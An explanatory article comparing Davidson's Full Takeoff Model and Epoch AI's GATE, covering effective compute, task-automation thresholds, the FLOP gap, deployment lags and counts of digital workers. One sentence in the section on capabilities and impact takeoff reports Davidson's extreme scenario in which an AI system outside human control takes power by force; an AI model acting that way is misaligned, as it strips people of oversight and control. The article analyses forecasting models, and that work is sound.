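# From trained model to deployed AI worker: what compute-based AI growth models assume

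## The steps between a trained model and economic output

Compute-based growth models are economic simulations that forecast output from the computing power available to train and run artificial intelligence. Older growth models make output depend on workers, capital and technology. The compute-based ones add AI that does work people now do, and tie the supply of that AI to the number of chips in the world and the quality of the software running on them. Two of the best known are the Full Takeoff Model (FTM), from Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), and the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, from *GATE* (2025) by the research group Epoch AI. Both produce growth far above the recent world average of about 3% a year once AI can do most work. Whether a real economy would grow that fast depends on the steps between a trained AI model and a finished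 product, some of which the simulations represent in great detail and others hardly at all.

### Training, inference and effective compute

An AI model goes through two phases. In training, computers process large amounts of data and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers (often trillions of them) that determine how it responds. In inference, the trained model does work such as answering a question, writing a program or reading a document. Engineers measure the computation in both phases in FLOP (floating-point operations). The *GATE* paper prices an Nvidia H100, the leading training chip when the paper came out, at about $30,000 for 10^15 operations a second, so a dollar of hardware buys roughly 10^18 operations a year.

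Training is a fixed cost because the owner can copy the trained parameters onto any number of machines. Running the model, called inference, is a recurring cost because every use takes up chip time. A firm that wants a second human accountant needs another person with years of schooling, but it can add a second copy of an AI accountant by paying only to run it. Developers spend heavily on both training and inference. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for inference and half for research and training, which had taken the larger share in 2024.

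Within limits, a developer can swap one kind of compute for the other, since a model that "thinks" for longer, or tries many answers and keeps the best, performs like a model with more training. GATE expresses the exchange as

$$C_{T+\iota} = C_T \times \iota^{1/m}$$

where $C_T$ is the compute in the largest training run, $\iota$ is the multiple of extra inference and $m$ lies between about 1 and 2. With $m = 2$, a training run of 10^30 operations and a hundredfold increase in inference give the capability of a run of 10^31. The user pays for the extra inference on every use, and the exchange stops working after a few factors of ten, so a task far beyond the trained model stays out of reach however long the model runs.

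Better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. Studies that the *GATE* paper cites put the time in which the training compute for a given benchmark score halves at 9 to 16 months. Both models therefore count effective compute, meaning physical operations multiplied by the efficiency of the software. In Davidson's illustration, one operation with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. For the largest training run, the sum is

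effective compute = software efficiency × operations per dollar × dollars spent.

Because the three factors multiply, their growth rates add. A slide deck on the framework, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, estimates that their product grew about tenfold a year over the preceding decade. Measured in powers of ten a year, spending contributed 0.5, algorithms 0.4 and cheaper chips 0.1.

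The same concern about raw operations applies to running AI. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. Effective compute is still a crude index because it does not distinguish between algorithms that do an old task with less compute and those that make a new task possible, and it omits training data.

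### The economy as a set of tasks

Both models link compute to output by treating the economy as a set of tasks. A task is a small unit of work, such as proofreading a document or checking a proof, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Automation moves a task from people to machines, often without moving the rest of the job.

According to the *Takeoff speeds report*, the full-length version of Davidson's study, the FTM weights each task by the share of all pay in 2020 that went to time spent on it. A task that fills 2% of the world's working hours at twice the average wage counts for 4%. The FTM's headline results concern cognitive tasks, which include anything a person could do remotely or does with the brain, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. With world output near $100 trillion and about half of that going to labour, Davidson values automating 20% of these tasks at roughly $10 trillion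 a year.

GATE orders tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, from easiest to hardest for AI, and gives them equal weight. If the automatable share is 0.3, AI can do every task below 0.3 and none above it. This makes the mathematics tractable but the model less realistic. GATE puts manual and mental work on the same scale and assumes that no new tasks appear as old ones are automated.

### Two models and their common loop

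Davidson built the Full Takeoff Model (FTM) at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations and put a public version online, as it explained in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*. The FTM estimates how many years pass between the point when AI could automate 20% of cognitive tasks and the point when it could automate all of them. The median across 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn assumptions is about three years, and the middle 80% of results run from under one year to over twelve. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three core production functions, equations that calculate output from inputs, for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each takes in capital, labour, effective compute and a level of automation, and the results set the capital, compute and automation for the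 next timestep. The estimate in years covers only what AI could do, which Davidson calls "capabilities takeoff". He considers "impact takeoff", the growth of AI's actual effect on the world, harder to forecast.

Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025. Ege Erdil started the project and developed it with Andrei Potlogea, Tamay Besiroglu and others at Epoch AI. GATE addresses a broader question than the FTM does, namely how investment, automation and growth move together under assumptions the user chooses. The first module converts spending into effective compute. The second converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI can do and the amount of AI labour available to do them. The third combines that labour with people, capital and natural resources to calculate world output. In its announcement of *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI reports model results with investment in compute above 10% of world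 output and growth at 2 to 20 times the historical rate during automation, but advises against reading these as precise predictions. The documentation describes them as forecasts conditional on the chosen assumptions, not Epoch AI's own view of the future.

In both models, investment pays for chips and research, effective compute grows, AI can do more tasks, output rises, and part of the extra output is reinvested. In the FTM, AI also takes over tasks in hardware and software research, which directly speeds up its own improvement. In GATE, research progress depends on the money spent on it, and productivity outside AI stays constant, so AI raises output only by adding to the supply of labour. *GATE* acknowledges that this may make the growth figures too low.

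The models differ in who decides to invest. The FTM sets investment by rules of thumb, and no firm in it works out whether an investment would be profitable. Spending follows recent trends until AI could automate about 6% of tasks, when the world "wakes up". The labour and capital in hardware research then grow by 17% a year instead of 4%, the corresponding inputs to software research grow by 25% instead of 20%, and the fraction of the world's computing power that goes to the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap. Davidson drew on precedents such as wartime munitions production and American defence research after 1945, and he calls these assumptions "hacky".

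GATE hands the decision to a social planner, an imagined single decision-maker who divides world output among consumption, chips, research and other capital. The planner maximises

$$\int_0^\infty u(c(t))\,e^{-(\beta-g_L)t}\,dt, \qquad u(c)=\frac{c^{1-\eta}-1}{1-\eta}$$

Here $c(t)$ is consumption per person, $u$ is the welfare a person gets from it, $\beta$ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, $g_L$ is population growth, and $\eta$ sets how fast extra consumption loses its value. In the basic version, the planner knows in advance how much compute full automation will take, and so invests long before AI earns anything. An optional setting removes some of this foresight. With the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI. Epoch AI calls this unrealistic and attributes it to another assumption, that software can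 replace people in every task without robots or other equipment. The planner also decides for every firm at once, so the model omits the step of persuading individual firms to buy AI.

### Five steps, and one invoice

For a trained model to raise output, five things have to happen:

1. AI can do the task.
2. Enough copies can run.
3. Organisations adopt them.
4. Workers and capital adjust.
5. Total output rises.

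A hypothetical firm that makes kitchen fittings has 300 employees and receives 5,000 supplier invoices a month. Four clerks compare each invoice with the order and the delivery note, enter it in the accounts and release the payment.

In the FTM and GATE, a laboratory can train an AI model to match invoices to orders as reliably as clerks do once effective training compute passes the threshold that each growth model sets for that task.

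AI can take over a task only if there are enough chips to run it at the scale the task requires. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses email as an example. If people write a billion emails a day, AI can replace them all only when there are enough chips for it to write more than a billion a day of similar quality. Similarly, if there were only enough chips to process a tenth of the world's invoices, AI could not take over invoice processing, even though it could do the task. GATE measures this capacity in digital workers, where one digital worker is the amount of running AI that does as much of a task as one person.

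Even if the chips exist, the four clerks at the fittings firm will keep matching invoices by hand until someone connects the AI to the accounting software, tests it on last year's invoices, decides who is responsible if it pays a fraudster, and satisfies the auditor. The clerks' work also depends on knowing which supplier bills twice and which manager forgets to sign for deliveries. Davidson's forum post *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* notes that the tasks in a job are hard to separate, and that firms normally reorganise their processes to allow partial automation, which typically takes decades.

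Some economists model firms' adoption of AI as a separate variable. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), the share of tasks that firms automate equals the share AI can technically do multiplied by a diffusion fraction, which rises along an S-shaped curve. If AI could do 60% of tasks and firms used it for a quarter of those, they would automate 15% of all tasks.

Compute may be a minor part of the cost of adopting AI. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that inference is cheap relative to the other costs of computer-vision systems, even using a high estimate that assumes a worker classifies one image every second. The comparison applies only loosely to invoices, because the calculation uses small image-recognition networks and a large language model needs far more computation per document. It does show that AI can be expensive to adopt even when it is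 cheap to run.

Once the system works, it frees up the clerks' time. Perhaps two of them move to chasing customers who pay late, while the other two leave and spend some months looking for work. Elsewhere, companies build data centres to meet the new demand for computing.

Total output has not necessarily risen yet, because the firm still processes 5,000 invoices a month. Output will rise when the former clerks produce something else, or when lower overheads allow the firm to make and sell more fittings. Running ten times as much AI on the invoices would add almost nothing, because the firm has only 5,000 deliveries a month to pay for.

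GATE's equation for the amount of a task that gets done shows where a model that treats compute as labour skips ahead:

$$T_i(t) = \begin{cases} L_i(t) + N_i(t) & \text{if } i \le f(t) \\ L_i(t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$T_i$ is the amount of task $i$ that the economy performs, $L_i$ the number of people doing it, $N_i$ the number of digital workers and $f$ the automatable share. As soon as invoice matching falls within $f$ and the planner assigns chips to it, the digital workers count as working clerks. The planner may still leave the task to people if the chips are worth more elsewhere, so the compute required still limits automation in GATE. The equation has no diffusion fraction, so it goes straight from the second step, running enough copies, to the fourth, in which the human clerks move on to other work. The FTM also skips the third step. Davidson lists the missing lag between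 developing and deploying AI among its limitations, though his definition of what AI can "readily" do makes some allowance for the work of installing it.

A model can represent each of the five steps or assume that it happens instantly and at no cost, and a single model can do both. In GATE, doubling the stock of chips quickly costs disproportionately more than doubling it slowly. Under the default settings, however, a clerk changes occupation instantly and at no cost, and the months of work in the accounts department are left out.

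## What it means for AI to be able to automate a task

Suppose the fittings firm has not yet connected any AI to its accounting software. Whether AI can already match the firm's invoices depends on how much of the installation work counts as part of that ability. Davidson included some of that work in his definitions, while Epoch AI included none in GATE's, so the two models' forecasts mean different things.

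### From a demonstration to daily use

Suppose a developer shows a firm's finance director an AI that matches fifty invoices without a mistake, but the developer chose the invoices, scanned them in the right format and left out the supplier who writes order numbers by hand. The AI can match invoices, but the firm could not yet rely on it. Such demonstrations can still attract investment. In *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an account of the FTM on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the model's feedback loop begins with rigged demos that persuade investors to put more money into AI.

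Davidson used a stricter definition. AI can "readily perform" a task if organisations would profit from doing the engineering and changing their workflows so that AI could do the task in practice, and if they could finish those changes within one year by making this one of their priorities. A task does not count if people would first have to do a great deal of work restructuring the process and preparing the inputs. Both conditions are hypothetical, so a task can qualify even if no organisation has ever made automating it a priority.

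The *Takeoff speeds report* leaves the price of running the AI out of the profit condition, on the grounds that computing is already cheap. When Davidson wrote it, a chip that performed 10^14 operations a second rented for about $1 an hour. A common estimate for the human brain is 10^15 operations a second, so the same amount of computation would cost about $10 an hour. He allows that heavy demand could push up the price of chips, and that the first AI able to do a task might be very expensive to run.

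AI can "readily automate" a task if it can readily perform the task and there is enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. The computing power required can increase as automation proceeds. For example, if AI takes over email and office workers spend the freed hours writing code, AI has more human coding to replace.

The adopted share is the fraction of tasks for which organisations actually use AI, as opposed to the automatable share. Even if installing AI for a task would be profitable and take three months, the task doesn't count towards the adopted share until the AI is installed.

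The FTM's headline result is a gap of roughly three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* also defines the milestones by what AI "could" automate, and reports a slightly longer median of 3.6 years. Either milestone can be reached before anyone has bought AI for use in the wider economy. Davidson's figure of $10 trillion a year for the first milestone is what AI could add if organisations deployed it wherever that was profitable.

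### Three hard cases

Suppose AI matches invoices as well as any clerk, but the fittings firm keeps its supplier records in three incompatible systems that would take two years to clean up. By Davidson's definition, AI cannot readily perform the task there, however large the eventual savings, because the firm could not hand it over within a year. If the clean-up would take eleven months, AI could readily perform the task, even if the firm never started the clean-up. A competitor with tidy records could switch next week, but the definition refers to organisations in general and gives no rule for a task that only half of them could hand over within a year. Invoice matching could also come within the limit without AI getting any better at it, if a later AI could do the clean-up in three months.

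The same accuracy can pass or fail the profit condition, depending on how easily people can spot a mistake and what a missed one costs. An AI that matches 5,000 invoices a month with 95% accuracy gets 250 wrong. At six minutes an invoice, clerks would need 500 hours to do the whole job. If the AI flags exactly the 250 it got wrong, clerks can redo those in 25 hours. If it flags nothing, someone has to check all 5,000. At two minutes a check, that takes 167 hours, plus 25 for corrections. The firm still saves more than half the work in that case, but it saves nothing if each check takes six minutes.

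The *Takeoff speeds report* lists reliability as one reason some tasks need more training compute than others, and contrasts driving with drafting an email, but it sets no reliability threshold. Its tasks are meant to be the smallest subtasks, so that AI either can or cannot do each one. Applying the definition to the invoices would require splitting the work into easy invoices, hard invoices and checking, then finding out whether anyone can tell the easy invoices from the hard ones in advance.

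Davidson defines the cognitive part of a plumber's work to include interpreting what they see and hear, choosing a plan and deciding what to do second by second. AI with a camera might do all of this and still need a person to carry out its instructions. A less skilled worker might then do the job for less, or the customer might pay the same plumber the same fee. The FTM's weighting by pay is little help here, because a plumber earns one wage for both thinking and physical work, and pay records don't show how to divide it. Davidson accepts that his $10 trillion figure is a bit high because many tasks have a physical component, though he adds that AI would probably produce more than the people it replaced.

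### Capabilities takeoff and impact takeoff

The headline result measures capabilities takeoff, the growth in what AI could do. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses world output to measure impact takeoff, the growth in what AI actually does. It counts AI's economic impact as significant once AI adds about $5 trillion a year, and as transformative once AI causes a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by making growth about ten times faster. As a working measure of impact takeoff, Davidson uses the number of years it takes annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 20%.

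AI's impact can grow more slowly or more quickly than its capabilities. Regulation or safety concerns could keep very capable AI out of most workplaces for decades, which would make impact takeoff slow. Organisations might instead adopt advanced AI faster than they adopted weaker AI, so that the effects of several generations arrive close together. Davidson describes an extreme case in which rules prevent almost any economic use of AI until a system outside human control takes power by force. He generally expects impact to lag behind capabilities, though he thinks superhuman AI might remove the delays itself.

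The FTM also projects world output. In the median results, output is doubling every 8.4 years when full automation is five years away, and every 0.7 years when it is one year away. Davidson warns that these growth rates are probably too high because the model leaves out the deployment lag.

Even the capabilities forecast depends on some AI being in use. In Davidson's first, simple calculation, people used AI only for demonstrations, and takeoff took about eight years. The full model, which added more bottlenecks but still had AI doing no work, gave about twelve. When AI in the model also did research and produced goods, the figure fell to about five. The headline figure of three years comes from simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, and it also relies on AI laboratories, chip designers and the rest of the economy using AI for work as soon as it is capable of it. A delay in those places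 would slow the growth of AI's capabilities as well as the growth of the work it does.

### The FLOP gap

To forecast dates, Davidson needed to estimate how much more effective compute it takes to train AI to readily perform all cognitive tasks than to readily perform the first 20%. He calls this the effective FLOP gap. His best guess is a factor of 10,000, from a training run of 10^32 effective FLOP for 20% of tasks to one of 10^36 for all of them, counted in operations with 2020 software. The gap doesn't account for whether enough chips exist to run the AI. The FTM models that separately, and in Davidson's simulations a chip shortage seldom limits automation.

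The evidence for four powers of ten is thin, and Davidson treats anything from one to eight as plausible. The training run for OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was about 300 times as large as the one for its predecessor, GPT-2. He guesses that crossing the gap would take two more improvements of that size, or about five powers of ten. Comparing brain sizes gives a smaller number. People with brains 10% larger score about five IQ points higher, and if that relationship held over a much wider range, a tenfold increase would be worth some 120 points. An AI model ten times larger needs roughly a hundred times the training compute, so the gap would be about two powers of ten. But the gap would exceed five powers of ten if the first 20% of tasks needed only training on problems that take seconds and the rest needed training on problems that take a month.

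The comparison with brains places intelligence on a single scale, which Davidson acknowledges is a weakness. Machines have long been far better than people at some tasks and useless at others. A pocket calculator, for example, can multiply seven-digit numbers but can't do an accountant's job. The more uneven AI's abilities are, the earlier it can do the first fifth of tasks, and the wider the gap between that point and being able to do all of them.

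Automating only part of a job can be difficult to set up, even when AI is capable of doing that part. In an example from the *Takeoff speeds report*, an AI can write a presentation from a plan in the right format, but someone has to produce the plan in that format. Davidson illustrates the effect with a hundred small tasks, ninety of which are needed for each job. Suppose that AI learns the tasks in random order, and that a firm can automate part of a job only when AI can do eighty of its ninety tasks. A typical job then changes little until AI has learned about 89 of the hundred tasks, and soon afterwards AI can do nearly all of every job.

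Davidson therefore chose a narrower gap, and gave this consideration a weight of four out of five, as much as any except the upper limit that the difficulty of full automation places on the gap. His one-year rule strengthens the case for a narrower gap. Weak AI does not count as readily performing a task, because the reorganisation it needs takes more than a year, while more capable AI counts because it fits into the existing process. The rule therefore moves the 20% milestone to a later and stronger generation of AI, and moves the 100% milestone less or not at all.

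The difficulty of deployment thus makes takeoff look faster in a model that has no deployment delay. If it narrowed the gap from five powers of ten to four, then at half a power of ten a year (the average speed in Davidson's simple calculation) the time between the milestones would fall from ten years to eight. Full automation would come no sooner, but the first milestone would come later. The argument is also somewhat circular. If crossing the gap took many decades, firms would have time to reorganise, and partial automation would come early after all. Davidson answers that his framework gives a crossing time of less than twenty years even for a large gap, but that time is short partly because he has already narrowed the gap.

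### The rest of the FTM's curve

The thresholds for 20% and 100% don't specify how much compute it takes to automate 5% or 50% of tasks. The main published criticism of the FTM's mapping concerns how its code fills in these values. The code divides the gap between the two thresholds, measured in powers of ten, into seven equal steps. It puts 50% of tasks four steps below full automation, 20% seven steps below, 10% eight and a half, 5% nine and a half, and the first task ten and a half. With Davidson's gap, each step is 0.57 of a power of ten, so 5% falls at about 10^30.6 and the first task at 10^30.

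Because the steps below 20% are the same length as those above it, raising the requirement for the hardest tasks lowers the thresholds for the easiest. Suppose a user of the model decides that the last tasks need a kind of training that takes more compute, and raises the requirement for full automation from 10^36 to 10^39. The user has learned nothing about the first 20%, so that threshold stays at 10^32. The gap widens to seven powers of ten, and each step becomes a full power. The threshold for 5% then drops from 10^30.6 to 10^29.5, which brings the "wake-up" of investors at 6% forward by about two and a half years.

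The opposite case gives an equally awkward result. If a technique could take AI from 20% of tasks to all of them with almost no extra compute, the gap would shrink to nearly nothing and the wake-up would be delayed by three years. An alternative version of the code, which sets the lower thresholds as fractions of the compute needed for 20%, leaves the wake-up date unchanged in both cases. When the last tasks are harder, it also lengthens takeoff from about 8.6 years to 11.

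Davidson replies that if tasks above 20% lie close together in difficulty, then, other things being equal, tasks below 20% should lie closer together too. That is a sensible default, but the FTM makes the gap a separate setting because difficulty may be spread differently at different stages. Davidson himself expected the stretch from about 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as long as the stretch from 20% to 100%, yet his best-guess settings make it less than half as long.

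A related objection applies to conclusions drawn by changing one setting at a time. Davidson finds that, for a given difficulty of full automation, a wider gap brings full automation sooner, because useful AI arrives earlier and speeds up research. This holds in the model, but in reality the gap might be wide because AI is hardest to install for the harder tasks. The same difficulty could make AI a poorer substitute for the researchers still needed, and could make inference-heavy AI too expensive to be worth using. Changing all three settings together can delay full automation in the FTM. Installation problems can therefore narrow or widen the gap, depending on which tasks they affect, and the single number for the gap does not show which tasks those are.

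### GATE's curve and its two ends

Epoch AI took the idea of the gap from Davidson and drew a simpler curve. In *GATE*, the automatable share $f$ depends on capability $C$, the effective compute of the largest training run after any boost from extra inference:

$$f(C)=\begin{cases} f_0 & \text{if } C \le T/10^{\Delta} \\[4pt] f_0+(1-f_0)\,\dfrac{\log_{10}C-(\log_{10}T-\Delta)}{\Delta} & \text{if } T/10^{\Delta}<C\le T \\[4pt] 1 & \text{if } C>T \end{cases}$$

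The share of tasks AI can automate stays at its starting value, $f_0$, until effective compute comes within $\Delta$ powers of ten of $T$, the amount needed for full automation. After that, every tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of percentage points to the share, until AI can do every task.

By default, $T$ is 10^36.5 and $f_0$ is 0.1. The user sets the gap as a fraction of the distance, in powers of ten, between the largest training run at the start of 2025 (5 × 10^25) and $T$. The default fraction is 0.55, although one heading in the paper's appendix gives 0.52. The distance is 10.8 powers of ten, so the gap is about 5.9, and the share starts to rise at about 10^30.6. From there, each tenfold increase adds 15 percentage points to the share. The boost from inference lets a training run about 300 times smaller reach the same point on the curve, but the resulting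 model needs more compute to run.

With the default settings, the two models give these thresholds, in effective FLOP:

| Automatable share | FTM (cognitive tasks) | GATE (all labour tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10^31.1 | the starting share |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^31.2 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^33.2 |
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^36.5 |

The columns agree less than their similar compute figures suggest, because full automation in GATE includes a plumber's manual work as well as the diagnosis, while in the FTM it covers only cognitive work. Both figures go back to Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, which estimated training requirements by comparison with the human brain and with evolution. Davidson took 10^35 from it for AI that would transform the economy, then multiplied it by ten for AI that could do every cognitive task. *GATE* took 10^36.5 as a rough central estimate.

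The units also differ, because Cotra counted operations with 2020 algorithms and GATE counts them with the software of early 2025. The notes on GATE's calibration describe no conversion. If the compute needed for a given result halves every 9 to 16 months, five years of progress would lower the requirement by a factor of 13 to 100, which is one to two orders of magnitude in a model where the whole gap is six.

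Epoch AI estimated the starting share from how much the world spends on computing, solving the model backwards for the share of tasks that would justify the spending. Computing's share of world output had risen from nothing to 0.1% by the 2000s, which in GATE implies that computers could do 10% of tasks. The paper also cites the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found a net change of about 10% in the task content of production between 1987 and 2017. Both estimates reflect what firms did with machines, so they leave out tasks that computers could have done but no firm had yet automated.

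GATE's curve therefore starts at the share of tasks for which firms have adopted AI and ends at the share AI is able to do. One curve can represent both only if firms always use AI for every task it can do, except those where people are cheaper. GATE assumes this, because its planner deploys AI at once, but it isn't true in a real economy with delays. Suppose AI could do 30% of tasks at the start and firms used it for 10%. GATE's curve would then start too low to measure what AI can do, and would climb too steeply, by 15 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute instead of 12. If the curve were meant to measure use, it would start in the right place but reach 100% too early.

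The low starting value probably doesn't distort the growth forecasts much. Epoch AI chose it partly so that running AI would be worth something when the simulation begins, and moving it anywhere in the permitted range of 0.05 to 0.2 changes the slope by only a point or two. The top of the curve matters more, because output in GATE grows fastest as AI becomes able to do the last tasks, and the model assumes AI starts doing them as soon as it can.

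The FTM has a milder form of the same problem. Davidson inferred from the size of the AI market, then estimated at $10 billion to $100 billion a year, that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. Sales are a better guide to what AI can "readily" do than to what it can do in a demonstration, because the definition of "readily" already excludes unprofitable and slow installations. But sales leave out any task that firms could have handed to AI within a year and had not made a priority. The inference also affects the headline result, because Davidson rejected and replaced any random draw implying that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This cut the median gap from 4 powers of ten to 3.3. If AI in 2023 could do more than firms had bought, some of the rejected draws were sound, and the remaining ones overstate the speed of takeoff.

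## How inference compute becomes digital workers

An AI model that can match invoices adds nothing to output until computers run it. GATE converts the compute used to run AI into an equivalent number of human workers for each task, and the FTM does the same more coarsely. Both project AI workforces far larger than the human one, so the definition of a worker matters.

### The compute one worker needs

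Each of the four clerks at the fittings firm matches 15,000 invoices a year. Suppose an AI needs 4 × 10^14 operations to read an invoice and compare it with the order and the delivery note. One clerk's work for a year then takes 6 × 10^18 operations, and 6 × 10^21 operations would do the work of a thousand clerks. *GATE* makes the same division for every task:

$$N_i(t) = \frac{C_{I,i}(t)}{R_i(t)}$$

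$N_i$ is the number of digital workers on task $i$, $C_{I,i}$ is the inference compute that goes to the task each year, and $R_i$ is the compute one digital worker needs for a year's work. GATE measures both compute quantities in effective operations, so better software yields more digital workers from the same chips.

Epoch AI set $R_i$ by estimating it for the easiest and hardest tasks and interpolating between them in a straight line on a log scale. It used optical character recognition, in which a computer reads printed or handwritten characters, as the easiest task. Neural networks of the 1990s needed up to about a million operations per character. At 20 characters a second, a year of reading takes about 6 × 10^14 operations, which Epoch AI rounded up to 10^15. For the hardest task, it started from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 operations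 a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year. Epoch AI raised this to 10^24 because the brain is unusually efficient.

The requirement for a task in between is $10^{15+9i}$, which grows tenfold with every 11 percentage points up the scale. The invented figure for processing invoices, 6 × 10^18, would put that task about 42% of the way up. At GATE's price of a dollar for 10^18 operations a year, one digital worker needs a tenth of a cent of hardware for the easiest task, about $30 for a task halfway up and $1 million for the hardest. Better software would lower these amounts. GATE's default ceiling on software efficiency is 10,000 times the 2025 level, and reaching it would cut the $1 million to $100 even if chips never improved.

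GATE's anchors are only rough guides to how much compute a digital worker needs. A machine that reads 20 characters a second around the clock reads about 630 million a year, while a typist who copies five a second for 2,000 hours copies 36 million. GATE's easiest digital worker is therefore equivalent to about 17 typists. The anchor at the other end is an estimate of how much computing a person's brain does, rather than how much a job requires. Users can raise or lower the starting point by two orders of magnitude, and the slope by the same amount, so the hardest digital worker could need anywhere from 10^20 to 10^28 operations a year.

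### Making up for a model that is too small

The straight line gives the lowest possible running cost, which applies when the AI model has had enough training for the task. A model with too little training needs extra inference to make up for it, so in *GATE* the full requirement is

$$R_i = 10^{15+9i} \times s_i^{\,2}$$

where $s_i$ is the factor by which the largest training run would have to grow before AI could do task $i$ without extra inference. If the run is already large enough, $s_i$ is 1. The power of 2 is GATE's default exchange rate between training and inference.

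A task halfway up the scale calls for a training run of about 10^33.2. If the largest run is a tenth of that, each digital worker on the task needs 100 times as much inference compute, and the hardware for one worker costs about $3,000 instead of $30. Once the largest run reaches 10^33.2, the extra cost disappears. Further training then doesn't lower the task's cost, but better software still does.

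By default, GATE lets inference compute grow by a factor of at most 100,000, which makes up for a training run about 300 times too small. At that limit, the hardware for one worker on the halfway task would cost about $3 million. GATE's automatable share still includes tasks this expensive, although the planner would probably leave them to people.

Four of the five powers of ten in that limit come from longer thinking and repeated attempts. The fifth comes from reversing "overtraining", the practice of training a small model for longer than usual so that it takes little compute to run. Epoch AI based the limit on work by Villalobos and Atkinson, who found in 2023 that most single techniques shift one or two powers of ten of compute between training and inference. Combining techniques shifts two to six, depending on the task.

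In a review for Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub asked for a clearer account of how inference costs change with model size. Developers generally charge the most per token (a fragment of text, often part of a word) for their largest models, which seems to conflict with the claim that a larger model makes hard tasks cheaper. Golub suggested that a larger model might solve problems more directly and so use fewer tokens, and wondered whether developers set high prices partly to recover the cost of training.

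A tenfold increase in training compute usually means a model about three times as large, which needs about three times as many operations per token. For the first explanation to account for the hundredfold fall in total operations per task in GATE, the larger model has to finish the task in about 1/300 as many tokens. That is plausible if the smaller model can only succeed by producing hundreds of answers and keeping the best. It is less plausible for work such as a long negotiation, where nobody can try hundreds of versions. GATE uses the same exchange rate for both kinds of work.

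### Three trillion workers on a tenth of the tasks

At the start of 2025, GATE has 10^28 operations a year available for running AI, and AI can do a tenth of all tasks. Some arithmetic with these defaults, which is not a result from the GATE paper, shows how lopsided the starting point is. If every automated task gets the same number of digital workers, there is enough compute for about 3 trillion of them. The world has 3.6 billion human workers, spread over all tasks. Each automated task therefore has more than 8,000 digital workers for every person who would otherwise do it. (In the equations, $N_i$ is about 3 × 10^13 and $L_i$ is 3.6 × 10^9, because both give the workforce there would be if the whole economy were as heavily staffed as task $i$.)

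GATE then adds the human and digital workers together, so on any task AI can do, one more digital worker adds as much output as one more person. But once there are 8,000 digital workers for each person they replaced, another 8,000 add little output, because the other 90% of tasks still depend on people. With GATE's default rule for combining tasks, and with people moved to the tasks AI can't do, doubling the compute for running AI would raise world output by about 0.01%, or $13 billion a year.

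Extra chips help more in training, but the benefit takes time. Even with the maximum boost from inference, the largest training run has to grow about 230-fold before AI can do any additional tasks. Until then, GATE's planner invests almost entirely for the future.

In GATE, compute is scarce only for the harder tasks. Matching today's human labour on every task would take about 1.7 × 10^32 operations a year, or 17,000 times the compute available at the start, and the hardest tenth of tasks accounts for 87% of that. The initial compute would be enough to match human labour on the easiest 53% of tasks if AI could do them. Automation of roughly the easiest half of tasks is therefore limited by what AI can do, rather than by how many copies can run.

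The shortage of digital workers for the hardest tasks may not last long either. Under the model's default settings, full automation needs a training run of 10^36.5 FLOP. If the planner could then use the same amount of compute for a year of inference, digital workers would do about 18,000 times as much of every task as people do today.

The GATE paper describes this as the accumulation of labour. Golub disliked the metaphor because chips, software and ideas are what accumulate, while a digital worker is only a copy of a model that someone switches on and off. The 3 trillion figure is therefore the number of copies that could run, and most of them would have no work to do.

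### Ten trillion copies in the FTM

Davidson assumes that AI able to do every cognitive task as well as a professional would need 10^16 operations a second with 2020 software, or about 3 × 10^23 a year. GATE's figure for the hardest task is 10^24 a year, but with the better software of 2025. If five years of progress reduced the compute needed to run AI by the same factor of 13 to 100 as the compute needed to train it, GATE's digital worker for the hardest task needs 40 to 300 times as much compute as Davidson's.

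By the time developers train such an AI, the FTM's best-guess inputs imply enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies, or nearly 3,000 for every human worker. A rough check gives a similar number. The training run takes 10^36 operations, enough to run 3 trillion copies for a year, and the largest run in the FTM uses only around a tenth of the world's computing power.

Davidson finds that runtime compute is rarely a bottleneck largely because he assumes that training takes an enormous amount of compute. A world with enough chips for a training run of 10^36 operations can also run many copies of the trained model. He acknowledges that if human-level AI took less than 10^28 operations to train, there might be too few copies to speed up research much. By the same rough check, 10^28 operations would run only about 32,000 copies for a year. Someone who expects human-level AI to come from much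 smaller training runs than Davidson did should also expect a shortage of copies when it first arrives.

The FTM divides the world's compute among several uses by rules of thumb. Within a few years of the investors' "wake-up", about a tenth goes to the largest training run. The share that runs AI for software research rises quickly to a cap of about 20%. Hardware research also gets a growing share, and the rest goes to producing goods and services.

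If 20% of 10 trillion copies worked on AI software, that would be 2 trillion workers in a field where Davidson counts tens of thousands of people at the leading edge. Research would not speed up by the same factor, partly because AI researchers need chips to run experiments as well as to think. In the FTM, this experimental compute plays the role that machinery plays in the rest of the economy, and a shortage of it can hold back progress however many AI researchers there are.

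In GATE, AI research has no separate share and depends only on money. More digital workers can speed up this research only by raising output, which gives the planner more to invest.

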